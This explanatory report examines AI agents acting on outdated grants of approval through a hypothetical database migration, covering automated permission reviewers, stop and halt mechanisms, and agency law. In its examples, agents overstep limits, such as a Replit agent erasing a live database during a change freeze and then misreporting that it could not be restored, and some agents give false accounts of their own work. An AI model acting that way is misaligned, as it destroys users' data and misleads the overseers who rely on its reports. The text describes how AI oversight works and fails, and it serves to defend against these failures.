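The choices follow some of Salerno and colleagues' advice that agents should distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. "Decide tomorrow" leaves the deletion in the plan, while "cancel the deletion" removes it. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may be approving out of fatigue. A request for approval to delete customer records should therefore have no "don't ask again" button.

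The system should fill in the facts in an approval request from its own records where it can, because the agent's account may be wrong. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe a coding agent on the Replit platform that erased a live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes. The agent said the data could not be restored, but a restore worked. An agent could make the opposite mistake and tell a manager that a permanent deletion is reversible.

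The slides also recommend tying each approval to one exact action and one exact state of the system. In their example, the approval lasts 15 minutes and works once. Just before acting, the program checks whether anything the person reviewed has changed. If it has, the program must prepare a new request. For the migration, the manager's approval should cover only this table as it stood at 20:00. If new orders arrive in the table at 20:30, the agent should ask again. An approval given at 20:00 would need to last slightly over an hour, unless the agent deleted the records as soon as the manager answered.

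### Can an automated reviewer replace the person?

In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Low-risk actions, such as reading files, skip the review. The reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no judgment on the rest, then reasons longer about any it flags. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user.

This reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test with the 1,053 testers. It stopped 800 that the testers approved and missed only 6 that they stopped, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The reviewer did equally well late in a session. For commands whose danger is clear from the command itself, using it is clearly better than asking a tired person.

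The reviewer has more difficulty judging what a user has agreed to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as approval for the action.

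An outdated grant is harder for the reviewer to catch because the user's words do cover the action. The reviewer sees the user's messages, most of the agent's actions and a file of standing instructions. In the migration, it would see that the manager asked for the originals to be deleted and that the agent was about to delete them. If the lawyers phoned the manager on Tuesday, the session would contain no sign of the call, so the reviewer could not infer that it had happened. The reviewer might still block the deletion because the instruction did not name the exact table, but it would be right only by luck.

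The reviewer might miss the order even if the agent had read it. Anthropic removes the results of the agent's actions, including the text of emails it opens, from what the reviewer sees, so that malicious text in a file or web page cannot influence the reviewer. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers can attach a note to a result for the reviewer to read, and a company could use such a note to report the status of its legal-hold register. The manager could also tell the agent not to delete the records, and the reviewer would then block the deletion. But the reviewer does not store such limits. It rereads the conversation each time, so compaction can remove them. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

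*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much permission reviewers depend on the information they receive. It tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks, such as cleaning up old files, where the user had left some limits unstated. The reviewers approved 54 to 93 percent of the actions that broke those limits. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

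When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the reviewers approved only 8 to 26 percent of the same actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones. Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not reliably help. The test used deliberately ambiguous requests and the added rules were complete, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. But they suggest that reviewers are much better at enforcing a limit they have been given than at guessing one, and nobody has told them about the lawyers' order.

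Codex's reviewer sometimes approved actions despite a stated limit. In one run, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them, usually because the harm seemed small or reversible.

An automated reviewer is therefore most useful for the hundreds of routine actions that would waste a person's attention. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Claude Code lets them write rules that force a prompt for chosen commands even in auto mode. The migration manager could use such a rule for the deletion and let the automated reviewer check the copying.

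### How surgeons confirm consent

Surgery has a similar problem, because a patient may sign a consent form weeks before an operation. The model consent form used in England's health service has a separate section in which a member of staff confirms, when the patient arrives, that the patient has no further questions and still wants the operation. Before the anaesthetic, while the patient can still answer, staff following the World Health Organization's surgical checklist also ask the patient to confirm their identity, the procedure, the site and their consent. The team pauses again before the first cut to check the patient, site and procedure.

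The evidence on whether the checklist works is mixed. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patient outcomes before and after eight hospitals around the world adopted it. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients, and complications from 11 to 7 percent. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) covered 101 hospitals and found little change. Deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent.

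Both studies cover the whole checklist, including checks on allergies, antibiotics and equipment, and neither measured how often the consent question revealed that a patient had changed their mind. They are better evidence about whether a required pause makes people pay attention. In an editorial on the Ontario results, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the checklist most likely failed because staff had not really used it. A hospital can require a team to tick a box, but it is harder to make them have the conversation the box is supposed to record. Similarly, it is easier to require someone to click an approval button than to make them consider what they are approving.

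Surgical teams have the advantage of confirming consent once for each operation, face to face, with the person who will bear the consequences. The migration manager gets a message at 20:00, perhaps alongside requests from several other agents. A company could make this exchange more like the hospital's by requiring the manager to answer the question about new orders in words before the delete option becomes available. That would take perhaps half a minute, which is reasonable before a permanent deletion, but it would soon become a formality if every command required it.

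## What should happen when nobody answers or the agent must stop part-way?

Suppose the agent asks about the deletion at 20:00 on Wednesday and the manager has not replied by 21:00. Nobody is there to decide what the agent should do next, so it needs a default chosen in advance.

| Default | Tasks it suits | Cost when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop everything | Those where any further step might do harm, for example because an attacker may control the agent | Harmless work stops too, and the task may miss its deadline |
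| Continue only with reversible work | Long tasks with many safe steps and a few permanent ones | The principal may cancel the task and waste the extra work, or a step may turn out to be permanent after all |
| Ask a named deputy | Those with a deadline, where another person can judge the question | The deputy may approve without knowing what the principal knew |
| Carry on | Those where stopping does the harm, such as keeping a vaccine store cold | The agent does something the principal would have refused |

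The migration agent should continue with reversible work, ask a deputy and leave the originals alone. By the earlier figures, keeping the records costs $1,000 a night, and deleting them with no check since Monday has an expected loss of about $12,960. Waiting twelve nights would therefore cost less than deleting the records without asking, as long as somebody answers by then.

Silence should not count as approval for a permanent step. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system of scientific agents with three levels of autonomy. The software does not approve high-risk confirmations or permission requests by itself at any level.

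An agent can also shorten the wait by asking sooner. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only intermittently and answers one question at a time. An agent with plenty of other work can do better by asking early, because the person can reply while the work continues. In simulations, a policy that took account of every agent's waiting question cut modelled costs by 18 to 31 percent on average, compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

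In the model, an answer stays correct once given, but approval for a deletion goes out of date. The migration agent should therefore ask early only who will be available that evening, and ask for approval closer to the deletion.

### Can the principal still decide?

The right default depends on why nobody has answered. Bucci and colleagues propose that systems track the principal's "subject agency state", meaning whether the principal can still authorize, redirect or revoke the work. A system would estimate this continuously from the principal's presence, replies and habits, and log every change. They define five states and propose a different response to each.

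| State | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Follows current instructions and accepts new ones |
| Temporarily unavailable, such as asleep or travelling | Continues within the limits already set, and waits |
| Impaired | Does only what the principal authorized in advance for this state, and holds any new instructions |
| Unresponsive | Works under a deputy, following wishes the principal expressed in advance |
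| Permanently incapacitated | Works under a legal instrument such as a durable power of attorney |

Suppose the manager is free to answer in half of all office hours. No reply at 03:00 is no cause for concern, but if each hour were independent, eight consecutive office hours without a reply would happen by chance only about 0.4 percent of the time. A day of meetings would make such a silence much less unusual, so the system should check the manager's calendar before contacting a deputy.

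Tracking people in this way could also take control away from them. A system might mistake an unusual week for impairment and put the person's instructions on hold, including an instruction to stop. It would be safer for the agent to obey a stop instruction whatever state the person appears to be in, and to hold only instructions that extend its work. Bucci and colleagues leave open who should decide which state a person is in, and note that no current authorization standard carries this information.

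Bucci and colleagues also object to systems that "fail open", meaning that they continue when they cannot complete a check. They believe most systems do this and that the failure goes unnoticed. Somebody would complain within hours if the migration stopped whenever the legal-hold register was offline, but the log would look normal if it deleted the records anyway. They therefore want a system to refuse an action unless it can confirm that the authorization is current.

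They allow exceptions for emergency access, for safety-critical systems and for cases where refusing would do more harm than continuing, provided the designer has planned and justified each one. The last exception is broad, since almost any deadline might seem to qualify, so the designer should write down the harms of refusing and of continuing before the task starts. An agent that cools a vaccine store should keep cooling it if the permission server fails, but that exception should not let it order new vaccines.

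An unanswered question should be treated differently from a failed check. While the manager sleeps, the system can still confirm that the grant is in force and that the register lists no hold, so copying can continue. If the register is offline, the deletion should wait even if the manager is awake.

### When the manager has left

Bucci and colleagues want the assessment made for every person in the chain of delegation. When the manager has left, it is more useful to track whether somebody entitled to decide about the records is available than whether the manager answers messages. A former manager might well reply "yes, go ahead" from a personal phone, and the agent should not act on that reply.

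Once the departure suspends the permission to delete, the system should send the question to the deputy the manager or the company named on Monday. If nobody answers by Thursday at 17:00, the grant expires and the originals stay where they are.

The company should name the deputy, because an agent trained to finish tasks might choose whoever seems most likely to agree. The deputy may not know about the lawyers' order if the lawyers told only the manager, so the request should explain that the manager has left and ask the deputy to check with the lawyers before answering. A handover list of running agents would also help.

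### Halting the migration at hour 50

Suppose the migration is running late, and someone halts it at hour 50 (Wednesday at 11:00), when the agent has copied 106,000 of the 212,000 records. The originals are intact and the company still uses the old database, so customers notice nothing. If the agent had deleted each original right after copying it, each database would hold only half the customers.

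A safe halt still takes some work:

1. The agent finishes or undoes the batch it is copying.
2. It records which batches it has copied and checked.
3. It cancels everything it has scheduled, especially the deletion at 21:00.
4. It tells the manager what it has done and what remains.

Cancelling the scheduled deletion matters most. If that job runs on its own at 21:00, it will erase 106,000 records that have no copy.

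Some operations must finish once they have begun because nobody can safely interrupt them. Databases can group changes into a "transaction", which takes effect completely or not at all, so the agent should never leave a batch half written. At the migration's pace, a batch of 100 records takes about three minutes. A person who presses "stop" during that time may see no effect, and *Research-Native by Construction* points out that a delayed change looks exactly like an ignored one. The system should acknowledge the stop immediately and show when the batch will end. Designers should also keep such operations short.

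An agent that saves its progress can resume without repeating finished work. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes software that records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again from the top, using the record to skip completed steps and restore its position.

An agent can still crash after it acts but before it records the result. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) recommends logging each action with outside effects before it starts. If no result follows, the agent sees a note that the outcome is unknown and that it should check before repeating the action. Some actions, such as copying a batch, may be harmless to repeat, but without this check the agent could also pay a supplier twice.

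The agent could also undo its work by deleting the 106,000 copies. That would restore Monday's arrangement, but the lawyers' order may also cover the copies, and deleting them would then breach it.

When nobody can undo an action, a compensating action may make up for it. If the agent has already emailed customers about the new system, it cannot recall the emails, but it can send a correction. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* treats compensation as separate work that needs its own authorization. This is sensible, since a correction could confuse customers further and the company might prefer not to send one.

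By contrast, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows a rollback when nobody answers a decision request in time. The software returns to a saved state and runs compensating actions to offset the steps it has already taken. That could work for a hotel booking with free cancellation. In the migration, if the manager didn't reply, the rollback would cause a deletion that nobody had requested.

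Much of this depends on preparation. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to prepare for a sudden shutdown before taking an irreversible step, for example by backing up data, doing a trial run and recording how to undo their actions.

### When the answer comes late

Suppose the agent asks about the deletion at 17:00 on Wednesday and receives a "yes" at 09:00 on Thursday. The manager may have considered everything they had heard by the time they replied, but they relied on the agent's request for everything else. Overnight, new orders may have reached the old table, or a hold may have appeared in the register. The reply may also be old, if the manager wrote it at 17:05 and a fault delayed it.

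Systems handle a late approval in different ways. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes software that saves the proposed action in full, lets the agent do other work, and resumes with exactly the same details once someone approves. This prevents the agent from altering the action after approval, but the facts may still change. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a system that records the approval as one more fact and then evaluates the action again under the current rules, so approval alone does not release it. The deletion needs both the saved details and the second evaluation.

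Before work resumes, the system should check that:

- the request is still open
- the person who answered still has authority to decide
- the facts in the request are still true
- no earlier attempt has already taken effect
- enough time and money remain

The request may have closed because someone stopped the task. Under Joshi's rule, stopping a task withdraws every open request, because a late click on "Allow" could otherwise still run the step.

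When a halted task resumes, its time limit and budget are easy to overlook, and a reply of "carry on" changes neither. Suppose the migration, halted at hour 50, gets permission to continue on Thursday at 09:00 (hour 72). Only eight hours of the grant remain, enough to copy about 17,000 of the 106,000 records left. If the servers cost $40 an hour even while idle, the company has spent $2,880 of its $4,000 budget, and finishing the copying will cost another $2,000. The agent should explain that it needs until about hour 122 and a budget of at least $4,880, and let the manager decide whether the migration is still worth finishing. It will also have to recopy any records that customers changed during the halt.

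### Stopping sub-agents and actions under way

The migration agent may have handed the checking to a sub-agent on another machine. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where someone terminates a supervising agent and its sub-agents keep running unseen. The obvious remedy is to pass the stop on to the sub-agents, but the common protocols do not guarantee that this works. According to *Airlock* (2026), A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, guarantees only an attempt to cancel, and an operator must cancel each task separately. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a server ignore a cancellation if it has finished the work or cannot cancel it.

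A report that something has stopped can also be false. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in a harness, the software that carries out a model's actions. The harness immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command kept running and took effect.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents and found that none reliably halted everything. In all five that can ask for approval before an action, the request paused only its own branch of the work. A parallel action in the same step went ahead, so a refusal came too late to prevent it. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, one of the six frameworks, all 577 actions that ran alongside a request took effect during the pause, while none of the 363 that depended on the approval did. Some frameworks also let actions take effect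 after a cancellation or timeout, and two repeated a completed action when they resumed.

These tests show what the software permits, but the fault may be rare in practice. Real models triggered it in 215 of 1,200 runs on tasks designed to provoke it. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and did not trigger it.

Khan also tested Temporal, a widely used durable-execution system that saves progress as it runs. It avoided repeating completed work but still let parallel actions through during a pause. A gate outside the framework blocked every fault Khan had measured, provided that every action had to pass through it. In the migration, the database could act as that gate by refusing any deletion under a suspended grant, whether the command came from the agent, a sub-agent or a scheduled job.

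Another safeguard works even when a stop command doesn't reach the sub-agent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that lapse unless the parent agent keeps proving that it is running. If proof were due every five minutes, an abandoned sub-agent would lose its access within about five minutes. A network fault would also cut off legitimate sub-agents, and another service might not recheck the credential for a job it had already accepted.

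Stopping every sub-agent can also interrupt authorized work, since a sub-agent may be working for another department under a separate grant. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* proposes ending only the work that depends on the withdrawn grant. Its protocol has three possible results: the work has stopped, it has not stopped, or its status is unknown. A lack of news never counts as proof that the work has stopped.

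No system can rule out a manager sending a stop while the agent's command is already on its way. Suppose the agent sends the deletion command at 20:59:58 and the manager, who cannot yet know this, presses "stop" one second later. Whichever message reaches the database first takes effect. Faster connections make this overlap less likely but cannot eliminate it. If the database checks the grant and deletes the table in a single step, it can at least give the manager an accurate record of whether the stop or the deletion came first.

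If the agent receives no response from the database, withdrawing the grant will block another attempt but will not show whether the original command worked, so someone has to query the database. Services often detect repeated requests by a shared identifier. However, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* warns that an agent may change its plan after a timeout and send a different request for the same action, which the service would treat as new.

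The company can make the deletion much less dangerous by having the database hide the table first and erase it a day later. Even if the order to stop arrives one second late, the company can still save the records.

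## Does acting on an outdated grant count as acting without approval, and who answers for it?

Suppose the safeguards fail and the migration agent erases the original records at hour 60. A human contractor who erased them after reading the lawyers' notice would have acted without authority and could owe the company damages. An AI agent cannot owe damages, so a person or an organisation has to answer for the erasure.

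### Why the law treats a program as a tool

Under the third Restatement, an agent must be a person, which in law includes companies and governments. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, explains that a computer program cannot qualify because it cannot hold legal rights or owe obligations. Legally, it is an instrument of its user, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

An employer is not liable for harm an employee does on a "frolic", meaning while pursuing their own business. DeMott sees no equivalent defence for harm done by a malfunctioning program, even if it fails in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated.

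The program has no authority to lose when it reads the lawyers' notice, so the Restatement's rule on changed circumstances does not bind it. The rule still applies to the people around it, including the manager, who is a human agent of the company. If only the manager knows about the order, the manager's own authority to have the records deleted very probably ended on Tuesday. The manager would then breach a duty by letting the program continue.

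American statutes on electronic contracts also treat the program as a tool. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction* contains the Act's main rule on programs, which is that two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. The Act's rule on mistakes protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's program, but not a person whose own program follows an old instruction.

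The United Nations commission on trade law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can copy into their own law (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid or unenforceable solely because no human reviewed what the system did. Under Article 7, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. To identify that person, a court could look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Article 7 does not determine who is liable for the action, which is left to other law.

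An optional Article 8 limits the rule. The other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This would rarely help a user whose grant is outdated. If the standing order for printer paper still runs after the shop has replaced its printers, the owner no longer wants the paper but set up the order and could easily have expected it. The supplier doesn't know the printers were replaced, so the owner probably has to pay.

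### Who bears the loss of the records?

Neither set of contract rules covers the deletion, because a company that erases its own records is not making or performing a contract. The loss falls first on the company, whose tool did the damage. If a court later asks for the records, blaming the software is unlikely to help the company. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

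The company would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Blycha and colleagues point out that the legal test is whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened, and that published incidents have put people who deploy agents on notice of unauthorized, irreversible actions. By the same reasoning, a company that lets an agent work alone for 80 hours should expect that circumstances may change in that time.

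The company can then try to pass the loss on, and its prospects differ between the variants.

| Variant | Who could most easily have prevented the deletion | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had read the notice | The company, by having the database check for legal holds, or the provider, by building an agent that acts on such notices | The company bears the loss unless its contract or the law of negligence gives it a claim against the provider |
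| Only the manager knew | The manager | The company bears the loss towards outsiders and may hold the manager responsible |
| The manager had left and nobody had taken over | The company, by naming a successor | The company bears the loss |

A claim against the provider may not be worth much. *Agents Aren't Agents* (2026) argues that if a provider advertises an agent as capable of complex tasks and the model misreads instructions, the provider has fallen short of the competence it claimed. But the paper notes that providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability and send disputes to arbitration.

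A court is now considering how much care a developer owes the public. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The suit follows alleged cyberattacks and does not concern outdated grants, but a ruling on what counts as adequate safeguards could affect them too.

The law can treat a principal as knowing what a human agent knows, but in the first variant it is unclear whether a company "knows" what its software has read. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on this but left the question to judges. One suggestion was to infer the user's state of mind from how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone started it. In the migration example, a judge who did this would look at Monday morning and miss the notice that arrived on Tuesday.

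### When an ended grant still binds the principal

A third party dealing with an agent usually cannot tell whether the agent's authority has ended. The law protects third parties through apparent authority, which binds a principal whose words or actions led the third party to reasonably believe that someone had authority to act for the principal. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) distinguishes this from actual authority, which depends on what the agent, rather than the third party, reasonably believes.

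Under § 3.11 of the Restatement excerpts published by the American Law Institute, the end of an agent's actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority. If a shop owner dismisses a human buyer on Monday without telling the suppliers, and the buyer places the usual order on Tuesday, the owner will probably have to pay. UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues* reproduces a similar international rule, under which the end of an agent's authority does not affect a third party who neither knew nor should have known of it.

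DeMott describes two cases that show how much the principal's conduct matters. In one, *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man used an email address at Recovery Express's domain to buy scrap railcars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The company had let the man use its office and email, but an email address alone shows only some connection with a company. The court observed that if an address were enough to show authority, even the night watchman could sign contracts as the president can.

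In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), the company's agent hired singers for recitals to show how faithful its recordings were. The agent had authority to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but hired the singers on ordinary, unconditional terms. The company had to honour those terms because such a limit was unheard of in the singers' business, so they had no reason to suspect it.

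A supplier may not need this doctrine for software, since an order placed by the shop's tool already counts as the shop's own. But the question behind the two cases, what the principal led the supplier to believe, is still useful when a grant has ended and its token still works. A token that only identifies the agent resembles the email address in *CSX*. One that includes the permission "may order paper, up to $500 a month" is closer to a job title, and a supplier could more reasonably rely on it. Relying on an old token is harder to justify if it carries an end date or if the supplier can check online whether the grant is still in force.

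*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a similar case under Indian law. A government department lets an AI agent handle complaints and refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees, and the agent pays a refund within that limit based on a false premise. According to the book, the refund is within the agent's actual authority and therefore binds the department. An action taken under an outdated grant is similar, because it is within the limit but the reason for it is wrong. Under the American rule, a human agent who should have seen the mistake might have lacked actual authority, though the person who received the money could still rely on apparent authority.

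### Should agency law apply to AI agents anyway?

Legal scholars disagree about whether the tool analogy still fits software that plans its own work. Kolt (2026) finds agency law a good guide to the problems because AI agents, like human ones, can know things their principals do not, and principals who control them closely lose the benefit of delegating. *The Phantom Agent* (2026) goes further and argues that attributing an AI system's conduct to people through agency law would achieve the aims of AI personhood proposals without making the system a person.

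*Agents Aren't Agents* argues against treating an AI model as a legal agent. The company that trains a model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds a product on it and the user all shape what the model does, so it is hard to say who the principal is. A model that has to follow all of their rules cannot give one of them undivided loyalty, and the threat of damages does not deter it as it would a person. The paper proposes making the provider the legal agent, fully responsible for what its software does. Its example is an invented literary agency, LitAI, whose software pitches new authors' books to publishers.

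The changed-circumstances rule would then apply again, because a company, unlike its software, can have authority and lose it. If an author wrote to LitAI that she had accepted an offer, LitAI would have to stop the pitches or answer for them. The arrangement suits a service that acts for clients, but it suits the migration less well because the company there runs the software itself.

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" with lasting and largely hidden influence over an agent that supposedly works for its user. She would adapt agency law to cover them. For example, a developer might train an agent to put finishing tasks above almost everything else, and the agent might then treat a doubtful notice as an obstacle. The developer would have made the agent more likely to act on the outdated grant, even though the user gave it.

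Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, propose that engineers treat agency law as a specification of harms to prevent. Engineers could enforce limits on authority in the interfaces through which an agent reaches other systems, train agents to be loyal, and have them explain a plan before carrying it out. This seems the most practical approach to outdated grants. The changed-circumstances rule would become a design requirement that the agent hold any step for which a human agent would have lost authority. But that requirement would not compensate the company that lost its records, which would still need a contract, a statute or negligence law to recover its loss.

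### Three tests for acting "without approval"

Some proposed rules would let an AI agent act only with a person's approval. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) defines one type of consumer agent as software that a user has expressly authorized in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner." On that wording alone, an agent with an outdated grant would still qualify, because the user could have revoked the grant but had not.

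The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability among the questions the resulting Senate bill leaves open. The firm's examples are an agent that follows an ambiguous instruction, one that exceeds its authorization through an error, and one that an attacker manipulates. An agent with an outdated grant fits none of these, since it may do exactly what the user clearly asked.

Suppose a rule forbids AI agents from deleting business records without a person's approval, and a manager approves a deletion on Monday. Three tests could determine whether that approval still counts on Wednesday.

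| Variant | The grant had not expired or been revoked | The agent had no notice of a relevant change | The principal would still have approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent had read the notice | Approved | Unapproved | Unapproved |
| Only the manager knew of the order | Approved | Approved | Unapproved |
| The manager had left, and the agent had not seen the order | Approved | Approved | Unapproved, if the company is the principal |

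The first test, expiry, is the easiest to apply because it requires only a clock and a list of revoked grants. But an operator could keep passing it by writing every grant to last ten years. A manager who heard about the order but wanted the records gone before the court case could say nothing, and the deletion would still count as approved. The test would also class a deletion as unapproved if the agent started it one minute after the grant expired, even if the manager was watching and content.

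The second test, notice, resembles the rule for human agents, and under it an operator is not responsible for facts that nobody had passed on. But an operator can evade it by keeping an agent ignorant, for example by cutting off its access to the mailbox where unwelcome news arrives. Courts limit this kind of evasion by counting what a person should have known. A rule for software could count a message as notice once it reaches any channel that the agent's job includes reading, even if the agent read the message and then lost it in compaction. The rule would still need a relevance threshold, or anyone could stop an agent's work by filling its inbox with vague warnings.

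**Present approval**, the third test, is the definition of an outdated grant and the only test that classes all three deletions as unapproved. It is also the easiest to abuse afterwards. Suppose an agent buys $10,000 of silver, and the price is equally likely to rise or fall by 10 percent before anyone disputes the purchase. If the buyer may say "I would never have approved that", he can keep a $1,000 gain but hand back a $1,000 loss, so the seller loses an average of $500 per deal. Desai and Riedl likewise argue that agency law cannot always favour principals, because they would keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest.

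The third test also requires an operator to comply with something it may be unable to discover. If a former customer has decided to sue but nobody at the company knows yet, a penalty for deleting her records would not make anyone more careful. Used alone, the test might even excuse an agent that exceeded its grant if the principal would have liked the result.

Combining the first two tests would work better. An act would count as approved if the grant was still in force and nobody responsible for the agent had notice of a fact that should have made them stop it. Notice to the principal or the operator, or through the software's own channels, would count, so the manager who kept quiet would lose the benefit of Monday's approval. A company that had left nobody in charge should not benefit from doing so, and could be treated as knowing what its lawyers knew. The lawsuit that nobody had heard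 of would not affect the approval.

These tests determine whether someone broke the rule, but not necessarily who bears the loss. A supplier who delivered in good faith may deserve payment even if the order was unapproved, and a company may have to bear the loss from an approved deletion.

### What would an outsider need to see?

An auditor or judge can't apply any of these tests without a record of what happened. The record for the first variant of the migration might look like this.

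| Part of the record | Entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The grant and its purpose | Monday 09:00, from the manager: copy, check and delete the customer records for at most $4,000 by Thursday at 17:00, because the company wants a single database | Whether the deletion was in scope and in time, and what it was for |
| The last renewal | None since Monday | How old the approval was |
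| What the agent had seen | The lawyers' notice, delivered on Tuesday at 14:00 and opened at 14:06, but missing from the summary made on Wednesday at 06:00 | Whether the agent had notice |
| The act | Wednesday 21:00: the agent erased the old table of 212,000 records, and the database confirmed it | What happened, and when |

The third entry is the hardest to keep. The agent might not open a message that reaches the mailbox, or might open it but no longer have it in context when it acts. The system should therefore log delivery and opening separately, and save the exact text in the model's context just before any irreversible step. The agent should not write the log itself, since agents have given false accounts of their own actions. Storing whole inboxes would create a privacy problem, so the log could instead hold each message's sender, time and digital fingerprint (a short code that changes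 if anyone alters the text), while the message itself stays in the mailbox.

Even a complete log would not settle the second variant. If the lawyers telephoned the manager, the agent's record would look the same as if they had never called, so an outsider would also need the lawyers' notes or the manager's call history. It would help here too if the agent asked the manager again just before the deletion. If the manager replied that nobody had said anything about keeping the records, that answer would be on file for others to check.

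### Proposals for proving who delegated what

Warner's bill would require some of this record. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that agents covered by the bill would need documented authorization and would have to record what they do. According to Biometric Update, they would keep those records in real time and give them to the consumer on request, unless the consumer had ordered their deletion. An agent could pass its authority to another agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and actions, and to delegate and revoke consent.

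Such records would show who delegated a task, whether the user had withdrawn the permission and what the agent did. But a list of actions would not show what the agent had read before acting, which must be known to apply the notice test. Similarly, the signed record of a user's confirmation in Liu and colleagues' draft standard is good evidence of what the user wanted on the day they confirmed it, but no evidence of what they wanted later.

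Other proposals focus on identifying who is responsible. Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it authority. They propose registering AI systems and tying each to an identified legal person. Software would check each act against machine-readable legal terms, including the law in force at that moment. These checks could detect a new statute on keeping records, but would detect the lawyers' order only if somebody had entered it. The paper lists parties outside the scheme as one of its limits and practical testing as an open question.

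In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach also proposes registering agents, partly so that money is available to settle claims when agents make financial transactions or create significant risks. An injured party could use such a register to find out whom to sue, which is useful when several companies have shaped one agent, but the register would not show whether the grant was still current.

Businesses can settle some of these questions by contract without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for companies whose systems deal with each other. The European Law Institute has not yet approved it. A buyer and a supplier could agree, for example, that orders from the buyer's agent are binding until the buyer tells the supplier that the agent's grant has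 ended.

A company also needs a contractual right to the records. UNCITRAL gives operation logs as an example of information that the law might require a party to disclose, but notes that the parties may not have access to them when an outside provider runs the system. The migration company should therefore secure this right before Monday at 09:00, because by Thursday the provider may have reasons not to hand over its logs.
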